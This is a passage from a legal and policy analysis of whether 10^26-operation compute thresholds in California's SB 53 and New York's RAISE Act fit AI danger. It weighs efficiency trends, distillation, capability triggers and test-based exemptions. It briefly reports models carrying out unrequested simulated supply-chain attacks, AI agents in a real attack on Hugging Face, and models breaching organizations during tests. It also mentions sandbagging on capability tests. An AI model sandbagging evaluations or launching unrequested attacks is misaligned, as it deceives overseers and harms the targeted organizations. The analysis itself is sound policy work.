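The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024, when no model in public use was known to have crossed 10^26 operations. Hooker called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." She cited small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. She also cited a public leaderboard on which a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

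Hooker attributed this to cleaner data, better training methods and techniques that improve a finished model without adding to its training compute. She also argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

Her examples are weaker evidence against the state laws than they appear. They compare models by number of parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of training text. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as many operations to train as a 176-billion-parameter one if its developer uses 22 times as much text. The leaderboard also included large models that their developers had trained badly, and a small model that beats one of those isn't necessarily as capable as the best large one. None of the models had used more than 10^26 operations, so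 the comparisons couldn't show how models above that threshold differ from those below it.

Both developers and states could cite Mertens and colleagues. A developer would cite their finding that compute accounts for only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, or 45 percent among major developers. A state would cite their analysis of the best model in each period, which attributed 77 percent of the top score in 2022–23 to compute and 88 percent in 2024–25. The later model used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the earlier one.

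The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Top-ranked models all require enormous compute, but compute predicts the rank of an ordinary model only moderately well. The developer's figure looks closer to what narrow tailoring requires, since a threshold sorts every model into one group or the other. However, much of the variation in that figure is among small models, and the state has no interest in which of two harmless small models is better.

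A court would learn more by comparing models fairly near the threshold, and on that comparison the study helps the developer. Even among models from the same company, and after accounting for release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. If that spread holds at larger scales, a model at the 90th percentile trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations could match one at the 10th trained with 10^26. But the spread is in exam scores, and some of it may come from developers who tuned particular models for particular tests.

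### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Developers also find ways each year to train equally good models with fewer operations, an improvement called algorithmic efficiency. An ability that took 10^26 operations when a legislature chose its threshold will therefore take fewer later. The rate of improvement is one of the least certain numbers in the debate.

Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate by adding time to the scaling law. They assumed that each year of progress had the same effect as multiplying a model's parameters and data by a constant factor, then fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months), so it fell by a factor of roughly three each year (range, 1.8 to 6.3). The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage, in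 which a model learns to predict text. It omits improvements from later stages, such as training a model to reason before it answers.

By 2025 there were many more test results to use, but no single test had lasted long enough to measure a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale, on which a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of compute:

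C = k log F + b

The coefficient k is how much capability a developer gains from more training compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The value of k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used the same recipe within each family, and it averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute required to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

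The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold fall each year, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from a factor of 1, meaning no improvement in efficiency, to a factor of 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, gives much higher figures. It tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on a general index of AI ability. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These figures measure how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with an ability that another model has already reached, and this catching up makes a threshold underinclusive.

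Each trend line is based on two to eight models, and the annual rates for individual scores range from about 2 to 30,000 times. A reader who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable and attributed the high result to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. The researcher removed both and still got rates of 16 and 44 times a year, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic also thought recent developers were more likely to train for the tests, but agreed that three times a year was too low for catch-up progress. The researcher's forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

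To find how much compute an ability will need after two years, divide 10^26 by the annual rate squared.

| Estimate | Fall in required compute per year | Range | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | About 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2 to 200, around its forecast of 20 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
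| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | Same forecast | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest of these central estimates, a developer could match a 10^26 model within two years using about a ninth of the compute. At a rate of six times a year, the later model would also fall below the European threshold.

A court shouldn't treat the agreement among recent reviews as independent confirmation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60, but the second range is taken directly from the estimates in the table. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy." One of its complaints is that an earlier Epoch paper assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. A critic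 argued that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. That decline partly reflects cheaper chips and changes in what companies charge, which don't reduce the number of operations a statute counts, so it can't substitute for the figures above.

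Efficiency may also improve at different rates for small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing modern language models with an older design. Together, the innovations the researchers tested made training only about eight times as efficient at a scale of about 10^15 operations. The advantage grew quickly with scale, as Epoch AI explains, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the state threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes more generally that better algorithms may help little until a developer has the compute to use them.

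This helps a state rebut the claim that anyone with a gaming computer will soon match a frontier laboratory. It helps less if the claim is about a rival that can train a model with 10^25 operations, because a training run that large can benefit from most of the same innovations.

### How a smaller model can match a larger one

A developer can stay below 10^26 operations and still get a capable model by distilling a larger one, so the smaller model doesn't have to learn everything from raw text. Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities for about 3 percent of its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold when one model learns from another. By that rough estimate, a distilled model trained with 10^25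 operations could match one trained from scratch with 10^26.

However, somebody has to build the larger model first. If its developer is covered, the state will already have a report on what that model can do, so the smaller one's abilities shouldn't be a complete surprise. This gives New York a partial answer to the charge that it was careless to drop distilled models from the RAISE Act. The answer fails if another company trains its own model on the larger model's output, because the larger model's report won't describe the new model or how its developer protects it.

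The statutes don't count inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers a question. A user can increase it by having the model reason for longer, or by trying a question a thousand times and keeping the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can often substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, likewise suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough computation after training, though he offers this as an illustration and not a measurement. He still considers thresholds useful for a first screening.

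Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model's performance eventually stops improving as inference compute is added, so a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more. The user also pays for the extra computation every time. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the same answer with 1,000 times the computation costs $10. That would hardly discourage someone who needs a few good answers about a pathogen, but it could be expensive for an attacker running thousands of hacking agents all day. Users of the largest models can buy extra computation too, so it doesn't necessarily close the gap between large and small models, but it can lift a small model past a fixed level of danger that it wouldn't otherwise reach.

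A developer can also use less compute by specializing, because most of a general model's training is on subjects unrelated to any given task. The available measurements are for mathematics. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard math problems, the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They thought some developers had probably targeted math. Pistillo and Villalobos give several examples of how much fine-tuning can improve narrow skills, including Minerva, a language model that Google fine-tuned on mathematical material using less than a tenth of the original training compute.

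Executive Order 14110 made a similar allowance by setting a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. That threshold reflects what officials expected and isn't evidence that models at 10^23 are dangerous. Lowering the threshold in the state laws wouldn't cover such models, because those laws exclude them at any size.

### Tests of models below the line

A challenger who cites a capable small model as evidence against the threshold must show that the model is below it. A challenger can't show this for OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, because its training compute isn't public. In the combined scores from Ho and colleagues, o3-mini ranks well above GPT-4.5, one of the few models that may have crossed 10^26, but this doesn't show that a model left out of SB 53 beat one that the law covers.

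DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a better example. Epoch estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, about a twenty-sixth of the threshold. The data behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* show Grok 3 reaching the 45-point level on the general index in February 2025. DeepSeek's model scored 65.9 that September, with less than a hundredth of Grok 3's estimated compute. The two models would still fall on opposite sides of the threshold if either estimate were off by a factor of several.

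This is strong evidence that the 10^26 threshold had stopped separating capable models from less capable ones within seven months, but it is weaker evidence about danger. The index averages ten benchmarks of general ability, and a model that has learned to reason step by step can do well on them partly by using more computation for each answer. A high score makes it more plausible that a model could help with a cyberattack, but the index doesn't measure how likely that is.

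Puri's *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined more than 5,000 open-source language models and found that the model size needed to reach one moderate score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It then estimated how much computing power a criminal would need to run disinformation networks, voice-cloning fraud, sexual extortion and similar schemes with models of under 30 billion parameters. Nearly all of the schemes could run on consumer hardware, and ten older data-center chips, which cost a few thousand dollars secondhand, would be enough for any of them.

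The simulation assumes that models of this size can carry out the schemes. Puri concedes that this is not fully proven, but he cites some support from experiments on people, including one in which language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

SB 53 addresses mass casualties and billion-dollar losses from a single incident. The state can therefore accept Puri's findings about small models and voice-cloning scams without conceding that the law's threshold misses the harm it was written to prevent. Those findings would count heavily against the state if its lawyers defended the law as a response to AI misuse in general.

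A more useful test would give the same hacking or virology tasks to models trained with more and less than 10^26 operations, with their safeguards removed and equal computing power for each attempt. The result would still depend on how hard the evaluators tried. A model that fails might succeed for someone with better tools, so a small model's success would be more convincing than its failure.

### Evidence that the gravest abilities appear first at the frontier

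The state's best answer to the evidence on small models is that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues this because those models have consistently been the leading language models. The article is not a study, but the near 5,000-fold growth in the compute of top-scoring models supports its premise.

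Events in 2026 fit the argument. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, switched off Astra's cyber safeguards and found that it completed an unrequested attack through a simulated software supplier in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in a real attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude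 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On biology, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

All of these models came from two of the largest developers, as the state would predict. But neither company has published the models' training compute, so the evidence connects danger more clearly to the size of the developer than to the threshold of 10^26 operations. This somewhat supports the revenue threshold, even though it is the part of the law with the weakest connection to danger in theory.

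The pattern may also partly reflect who gets tested. Large developers run more evaluations, publish more of the results and give government testers early access. If a small company's model had the same abilities, outsiders might take longer to discover them. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol avoids this problem because the same institute tested both, but it covers only two generations of one company's models and includes no model below the threshold.

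If the state is right that dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, its threshold works until models trained with less compute catch up. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations. If the compute required for that ability falls threefold a year, every model that has it will be above the 10^26 threshold for about 25 months. The period is about 15 months if required compute falls sixfold a year, and about 10 months if it falls sixteenfold. There is no such period if the ability first appears at exactly 10^26.

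Ten months may be long enough for a disclosure law to be useful, though it is a short time for a law meant to keep an ability out of the wrong hands. A published assessment or incident report can warn governments, hospitals and software companies about an ability before it spreads to models the law doesn't cover. The state would do better to defend its reporting duties as an early warning than as a way to contain the danger.

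### How a fixed line ages

The objection that a fixed threshold leaves out too much gets stronger over time under any of the central estimates. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that thresholds would stop working altogether if a dangerous model could be trained on a single consumer chip.

It is less clear whether the threshold also covers more and more harmless models. The number of covered models will grow, and Kumar and Manning warn that the growth accelerates, which could strain regulators and burden developers excessively. But the same efficiency gains make each covered model more capable. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer that uses 10^26 operations in 2027 can train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 in 2025. A mediocre 2027 chatbot just above the threshold could therefore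 be more dangerous than the best model of 2025.

Its developer would respond that free models may already give the same help. By that measure the threshold does become more overinclusive every year.

California's definition of catastrophic risk favors the state here. It excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't escape the definition by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. A court applying *Ward* could still ask whether burdening one more model does any good when many others already give that answer.

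A legislature would have trouble fixing both problems by changing the threshold, and leaving it at 10^26 operations would fix neither. Even at the slowest central estimate, the legislature would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to keep covering an ability that originally took 10^26, but it would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the frontier. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Two years of that growth would raise the threshold to 2.5 × 10^27, about 225 times the level needed to keep covering the same ability.

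## Other ways to draw the line

A developer who proves that a threshold of 10^26 operations is a poor measure of danger still has to propose a better rule. *McCullen* requires a state to show that the obvious alternatives would fail, but an alternative helps the developer only if it burdens substantially less speech and protects the public about as well. Most of the rules critics prefer to a compute threshold meet only one of these conditions.

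### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the main defense of such thresholds, concedes that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk" and proposes using it mainly to decide which models to examine more closely.

In their scheme, a developer above the threshold notifies the government, tests the model and assesses its risks. The results determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer can drop any precautions that prove unnecessary. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of doing a thorough risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. They also argue that duties triggered by a cruder measure should be cheaper to meet and easier to lift.

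They also rated the alternatives. The table shows some of their ratings, which they describe as a first pass.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
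| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Effective compute is the number of operations a model would have needed with older methods, so it accounts for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate it, so Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet. Every metric in the table that can track risk better than training compute is either harder to measure or unavailable before training.

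In April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo sent California's working group comments on its draft report. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), but the two wrote in their own names. They granted that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is, but they preferred compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They also answered the objection that a small model can make up for its size by reasoning longer. Between two models with the same inference compute, they wrote, the one with more training compute tends to perform better.

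But they also urged the working group to recommend pairing compute with capability tests and to suggest ways for a developer to earn an exemption. The group published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) that June, about three months before SB 53 became law. A challenger could therefore show that the state's advisers had heard about exemptions in time for the Legislature to consider them.

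Compute may also be getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a statute has to answer, including whether to count the operations that generate synthetic training data, whether to count those lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Two states could both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and still cover different models because they answered these questions differently.

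Arnold and Bernardo think developers will usually know whether a law covers them, because models tend to differ in compute by factors of ten. That is true of most models, but a few disputes near the line would weaken a threshold whose main advantage is clarity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) attributes that clarity to a period when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, which takes so many chips and so much energy that regulators can track it.

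The filter argument supports only part of SB 53. Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to trigger duties like release reports and risk assessments. But their scheme has a second stage, in which a developer with good test results can drop some duties, and SB 53 has no such stage. A state that relies on their paper to defend its threshold would also be citing an argument for an exemption.

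### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies duties only to models that testing has shown to be dangerous. In theory, it covers all dangerous models and no others, regardless of size.

The federal government has adopted a capability threshold for a voluntary program. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, has only a consulting role. Developers could ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted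 partners.

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria."

A challenger could cite the order as proof that officials can sort models by ability, but it is weak proof for a state law. A voluntary program can keep its benchmark secret, while a state that fines developers has to tell them in advance what the law covers. The federal benchmark also tests only cyber abilities. SB 53 also covers biological weapons and loss of control, which would each need their own tests.

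The larger difficulty is that no one knows whether the trigger applies until someone tests the model. If developers choose which models to test, they have a reason not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating or disclosing dangerous properties, while the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about those properties. Heim and Koessler add that a company could choose easy tests or make its model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Even honest tests may clear many dangerous models, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

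A state can avoid the first problem by requiring every developer to test, but then the law reaches far more developers than a compute threshold does. Test results also come too late to prompt precautions during training, so a developer that learns on the last day of a three-month run that its model is dangerous may have left the weights poorly protected until then.

Capability tests could instead supplement a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously suggest that a law might cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. SB 1047, at least in its mid-2024 form, had a similar provision for models with abilities equivalent to those of the largest models. Adding such a test would bring in the rival with the dangerous 5 × 10^25 model, but the law would still cover the company with the mediocre chatbot.

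### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

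Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold, whereas a spending trigger would have covered its developer and everything that company built. They also point to dangers that don't come from any single large model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models that together can do things none could do alone.

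SB 53 already works partly this way, since its framework requirement applies to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a combination a sensible intermediate step.

A spending trigger would probably fit the danger better than SB 53's revenue threshold. It would cover a well-funded lab with no sales, and it would exempt the company with the mediocre chatbot unless that company spent more than its entire $600 million revenue on AI research. New York briefly had a version of this trigger in the original RAISE Act, which counted a developer's total spending on compute for frontier models, so the state would have trouble arguing that it is unworkable.

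But spending is no better than compute for judging how dangerous a particular model is. A spending trigger would impose every duty on a company that spends $1.5 billion a year on harmless models and none on a company that makes a dangerous model for $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the second problem. They expect a spending trigger to remain necessary but not sufficient if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, and they admit they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier.

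A spending trigger that covers so few companies also invites comparison with Minnesota's tax on 11 newspaper publishers. The comparison is no worse for a spending trigger than for SB 53, but it wouldn't give developers a constitutional improvement on this point.

A revenue threshold without a compute threshold would be worse on both counts. California's climate-risk law, SB 261, uses the same $500 million figure and covers roughly 2,675 companies. An AI law would cover only those that train general-purpose models, but that would include a bank that had trained a small one for its own staff. It would still leave out a laboratory with no sales. Revenue may roughly track how many people use a company's products, and Heim and Koessler think the number of users is a good guide to the risk of accidents but a poor guide to the risk that someone steals a model or that the model acts against its developer's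 aims, both of which can happen before it has any users.

### Exemptions for models that pass

The European Union already presumes that a model above a compute threshold poses systemic risk, but exempts a provider that rebuts the presumption. As Heim and Koessler read the law, that provider can then stop the additional evaluations and risk assessments and drop its precautionary security measures.

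Arnold and Bernardo describe several ways to design an exemption. A developer could certify its own model, or the law could require approval from an independent tester or a regulator. The exemption could be permanent or temporary. A state could also lift some duties without relying on laboratory tests, once a model had been used for months without materially contributing to a particular risk, or once people had mostly stopped using it.

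Time in use would be a good reason to end continuing duties, but it comes too late to affect the report at release. It is also better evidence about some dangers than others. If millions of people have used a model for a year without a serious cyberattack, that is some evidence about cyberattacks, but little evidence about a pathogen that one person might be quietly working on.

Of the alternatives, an exemption would change the current laws least. The threshold keeps its advantages, because a developer still knows before training that it will have to test. Only developers with good test results qualify, so developers have a strong reason to run the tests. This reverses the incentive that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan, although it also gives developers a new reason to choose tests their models will pass.

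### Thresholds that officials must revise

An exemption does not address smaller models that become dangerous as training methods improve. Arnold and Bernardo expect every fixed threshold to become obsolete, so they consider regular updating perhaps the most important part of any AI policy. They noted that the final version of SB 1047 provided for no updates except an inflation adjustment.

SB 53 does only slightly better. Its annual review can lead only to recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. The review had produced nothing public by early December 2026. European law, by contrast, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary.

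An annual review may also be too slow. Heim and Koessler, writing about Executive Order 14110, recommended checking its threshold at least every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, waiting a year for the review and another for the Legislature to act would leave the threshold out of date by a factor of nine.

The compute threshold could instead move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at any time. If the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25. But the leading developers no longer publish their totals, so a smaller company couldn't calculate the threshold. The threshold would also rise as the largest models used more compute, and it would stop covering older abilities.

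An agency could change a threshold faster than the Legislature could, but that power would also let officials threaten particular developers. The Supreme Court saw the same danger in Minnesota's newspaper tax. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause that limits any update to the most advanced models in some field, or to models that substantially increase a named risk. They also recommend fixed dates and public comment. These limits would give an agency less room to favor anyone.

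As an alternative under *Ward*, regular revision of the thresholds helps the state more than a challenger. It would not exempt any developer the law covers today, and California can reply that it already has a version of this. That reply would be stronger if the review had led to a change.

### An example with 600 models

To compare these rules, suppose developers release 600 models. Forty are above the compute threshold, and ten of those are dangerous. Of the 560 below it, two are dangerous. A law that uses the compute threshold would impose unnecessary duties on developers for 30 harmless models and no duties for two dangerous ones.

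A capability trigger with perfect tests would impose the full duties on all 12 dangerous models and no others. But developers would have to test all 600 models, 588 of which are harmless. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a test costs.

Suppose the full duties cost $1 million per model. The compute threshold then costs the developers of harmless models $30 million. Testing 588 harmless models costs less than that only if each test costs under about $51,000. The table compares four rules at three prices, still assuming perfect tests. Under the last rule, developers run a $10,000 screening test on all 600 models. The screening test flags the 12 dangerous models and 48 harmless ones, and only those 60 need the full test.

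| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Cost to harmless models if a full test costs $20,000 | If it costs $100,000 | If it costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 2 | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Capability trigger | 0 | $11.8 million | $58.8 million | $294 million |
| Compute threshold with an exemption after testing | 2 | $0.6 million | $3 million | $15 million |
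| Screening test, then a full test | 0 | $6.8 million | $10.7 million | $29.9 million |

The capability trigger is the better rule when tests are cheap but much worse when they are expensive. The exemption costs less than the plain threshold at all three test prices and misses the same two models. Screening also does well unless the full test costs about half as much as the duties it replaces.

The number of dangerous small models matters as much as the price of a test. If only two of the 560 models below the threshold are dangerous, a model above it is 70 times as likely to be dangerous as one below it, so the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones very well. At $100,000 a test, switching to the capability trigger would then cost the developers of harmless models another $28.8 million to find two more dangerous models, or $14.4 million for each.

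Now suppose that 40 of the small models are dangerous. The compute threshold covers only ten of the 50 dangerous models. The capability trigger would cover the other 40 for an extra $25 million, or about $625,000 each. If 140 of the small models were dangerous, a quarter of the models on each side of the threshold would be dangerous. The threshold would then be no better than choosing models at random, which is much the same defect that Cincinnati's newsrack ban had.

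Tests make mistakes, and because most of the models are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms affects many of them. Suppose, using the original figures, that the tests wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless models. Even if the tests cost nothing, about 29 of the 588 harmless models would then have the full duties, almost as many as under the compute threshold. If the tests also overlooked one dangerous model in six, the capability trigger would miss two of the 12, as many as the compute threshold does.

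A court wouldn't decide the case from dollar figures like these, because the First Amendment protects speech, and running a test is conduct. If each developer had to file only a short confidential statement of the result, a challenger could argue that 588 short statements burden speech less than 30 sets of published frameworks and reports. The state would answer that 558 of those statements would come from developers of harmless models, who currently have no duties. *Ward* doesn't settle whether a small burden on many speakers is lighter than a large burden on a few.

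### The challenger's best reply

A developer can accept the threshold of 10^26 operations and ask only for an exemption after testing, without having to defend a capability trigger for every model. At $100,000 a test, this exemption removes 90 percent of the cost to harmless models in the example without exempting any additional dangerous models. The real saving could be larger, because SB 53 already requires a large developer that has promised to test its models to do so, and using those results would cost nothing extra.

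Under *McCullen*, California cannot reject this alternative merely because it would be inconvenient to administer. The state would also have trouble claiming that nobody had thought of it, given the advice its working group received.

California's better answer is that the tests aren't reliable enough. Suppose they miss one dangerous model in ten. The exemption would exempt one of the ten dangerous models above the threshold, along with the 30 harmless ones. To save other companies $27 million in paperwork, the state would stop requiring a safety framework for a model that might contribute to more than 50 deaths. *Clark* leaves that kind of choice largely to legislators. However, California would need evidence of how often the tests fail, and that evidence could change from year to year as testing improves.

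The developer could make its proposal harder to reject by asking for a narrower exemption. It could still publish a release report with its test results, have an independent tester confirm them, and accept an exemption that expires after a year or when the model is substantially changed. The public would then learn about the tests, and a mistake would last only until the next test. The developer would not have to file quarterly summaries or other continuing paperwork for that model, but it would still need a framework for any other frontier model that hadn't passed.

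An exemption would also help the state cover dangerous small models if it lowered the threshold at the same time. Suppose a threshold of 10^25 operations covered 100 of the 600 models, including all 12 dangerous ones. Without an exemption, developers of the 88 harmless models would have the full duties, at a cost of $88 million. With an exemption and tests at $100,000 each, the cost would be $8.8 million. If the tests were accurate, that rule would cover every dangerous model and cost developers of harmless ones less than a third of what the present threshold does. But the developers of the 58 harmless models between the two thresholds would have to start testing, and they would have a First Amendment complaint of their own.
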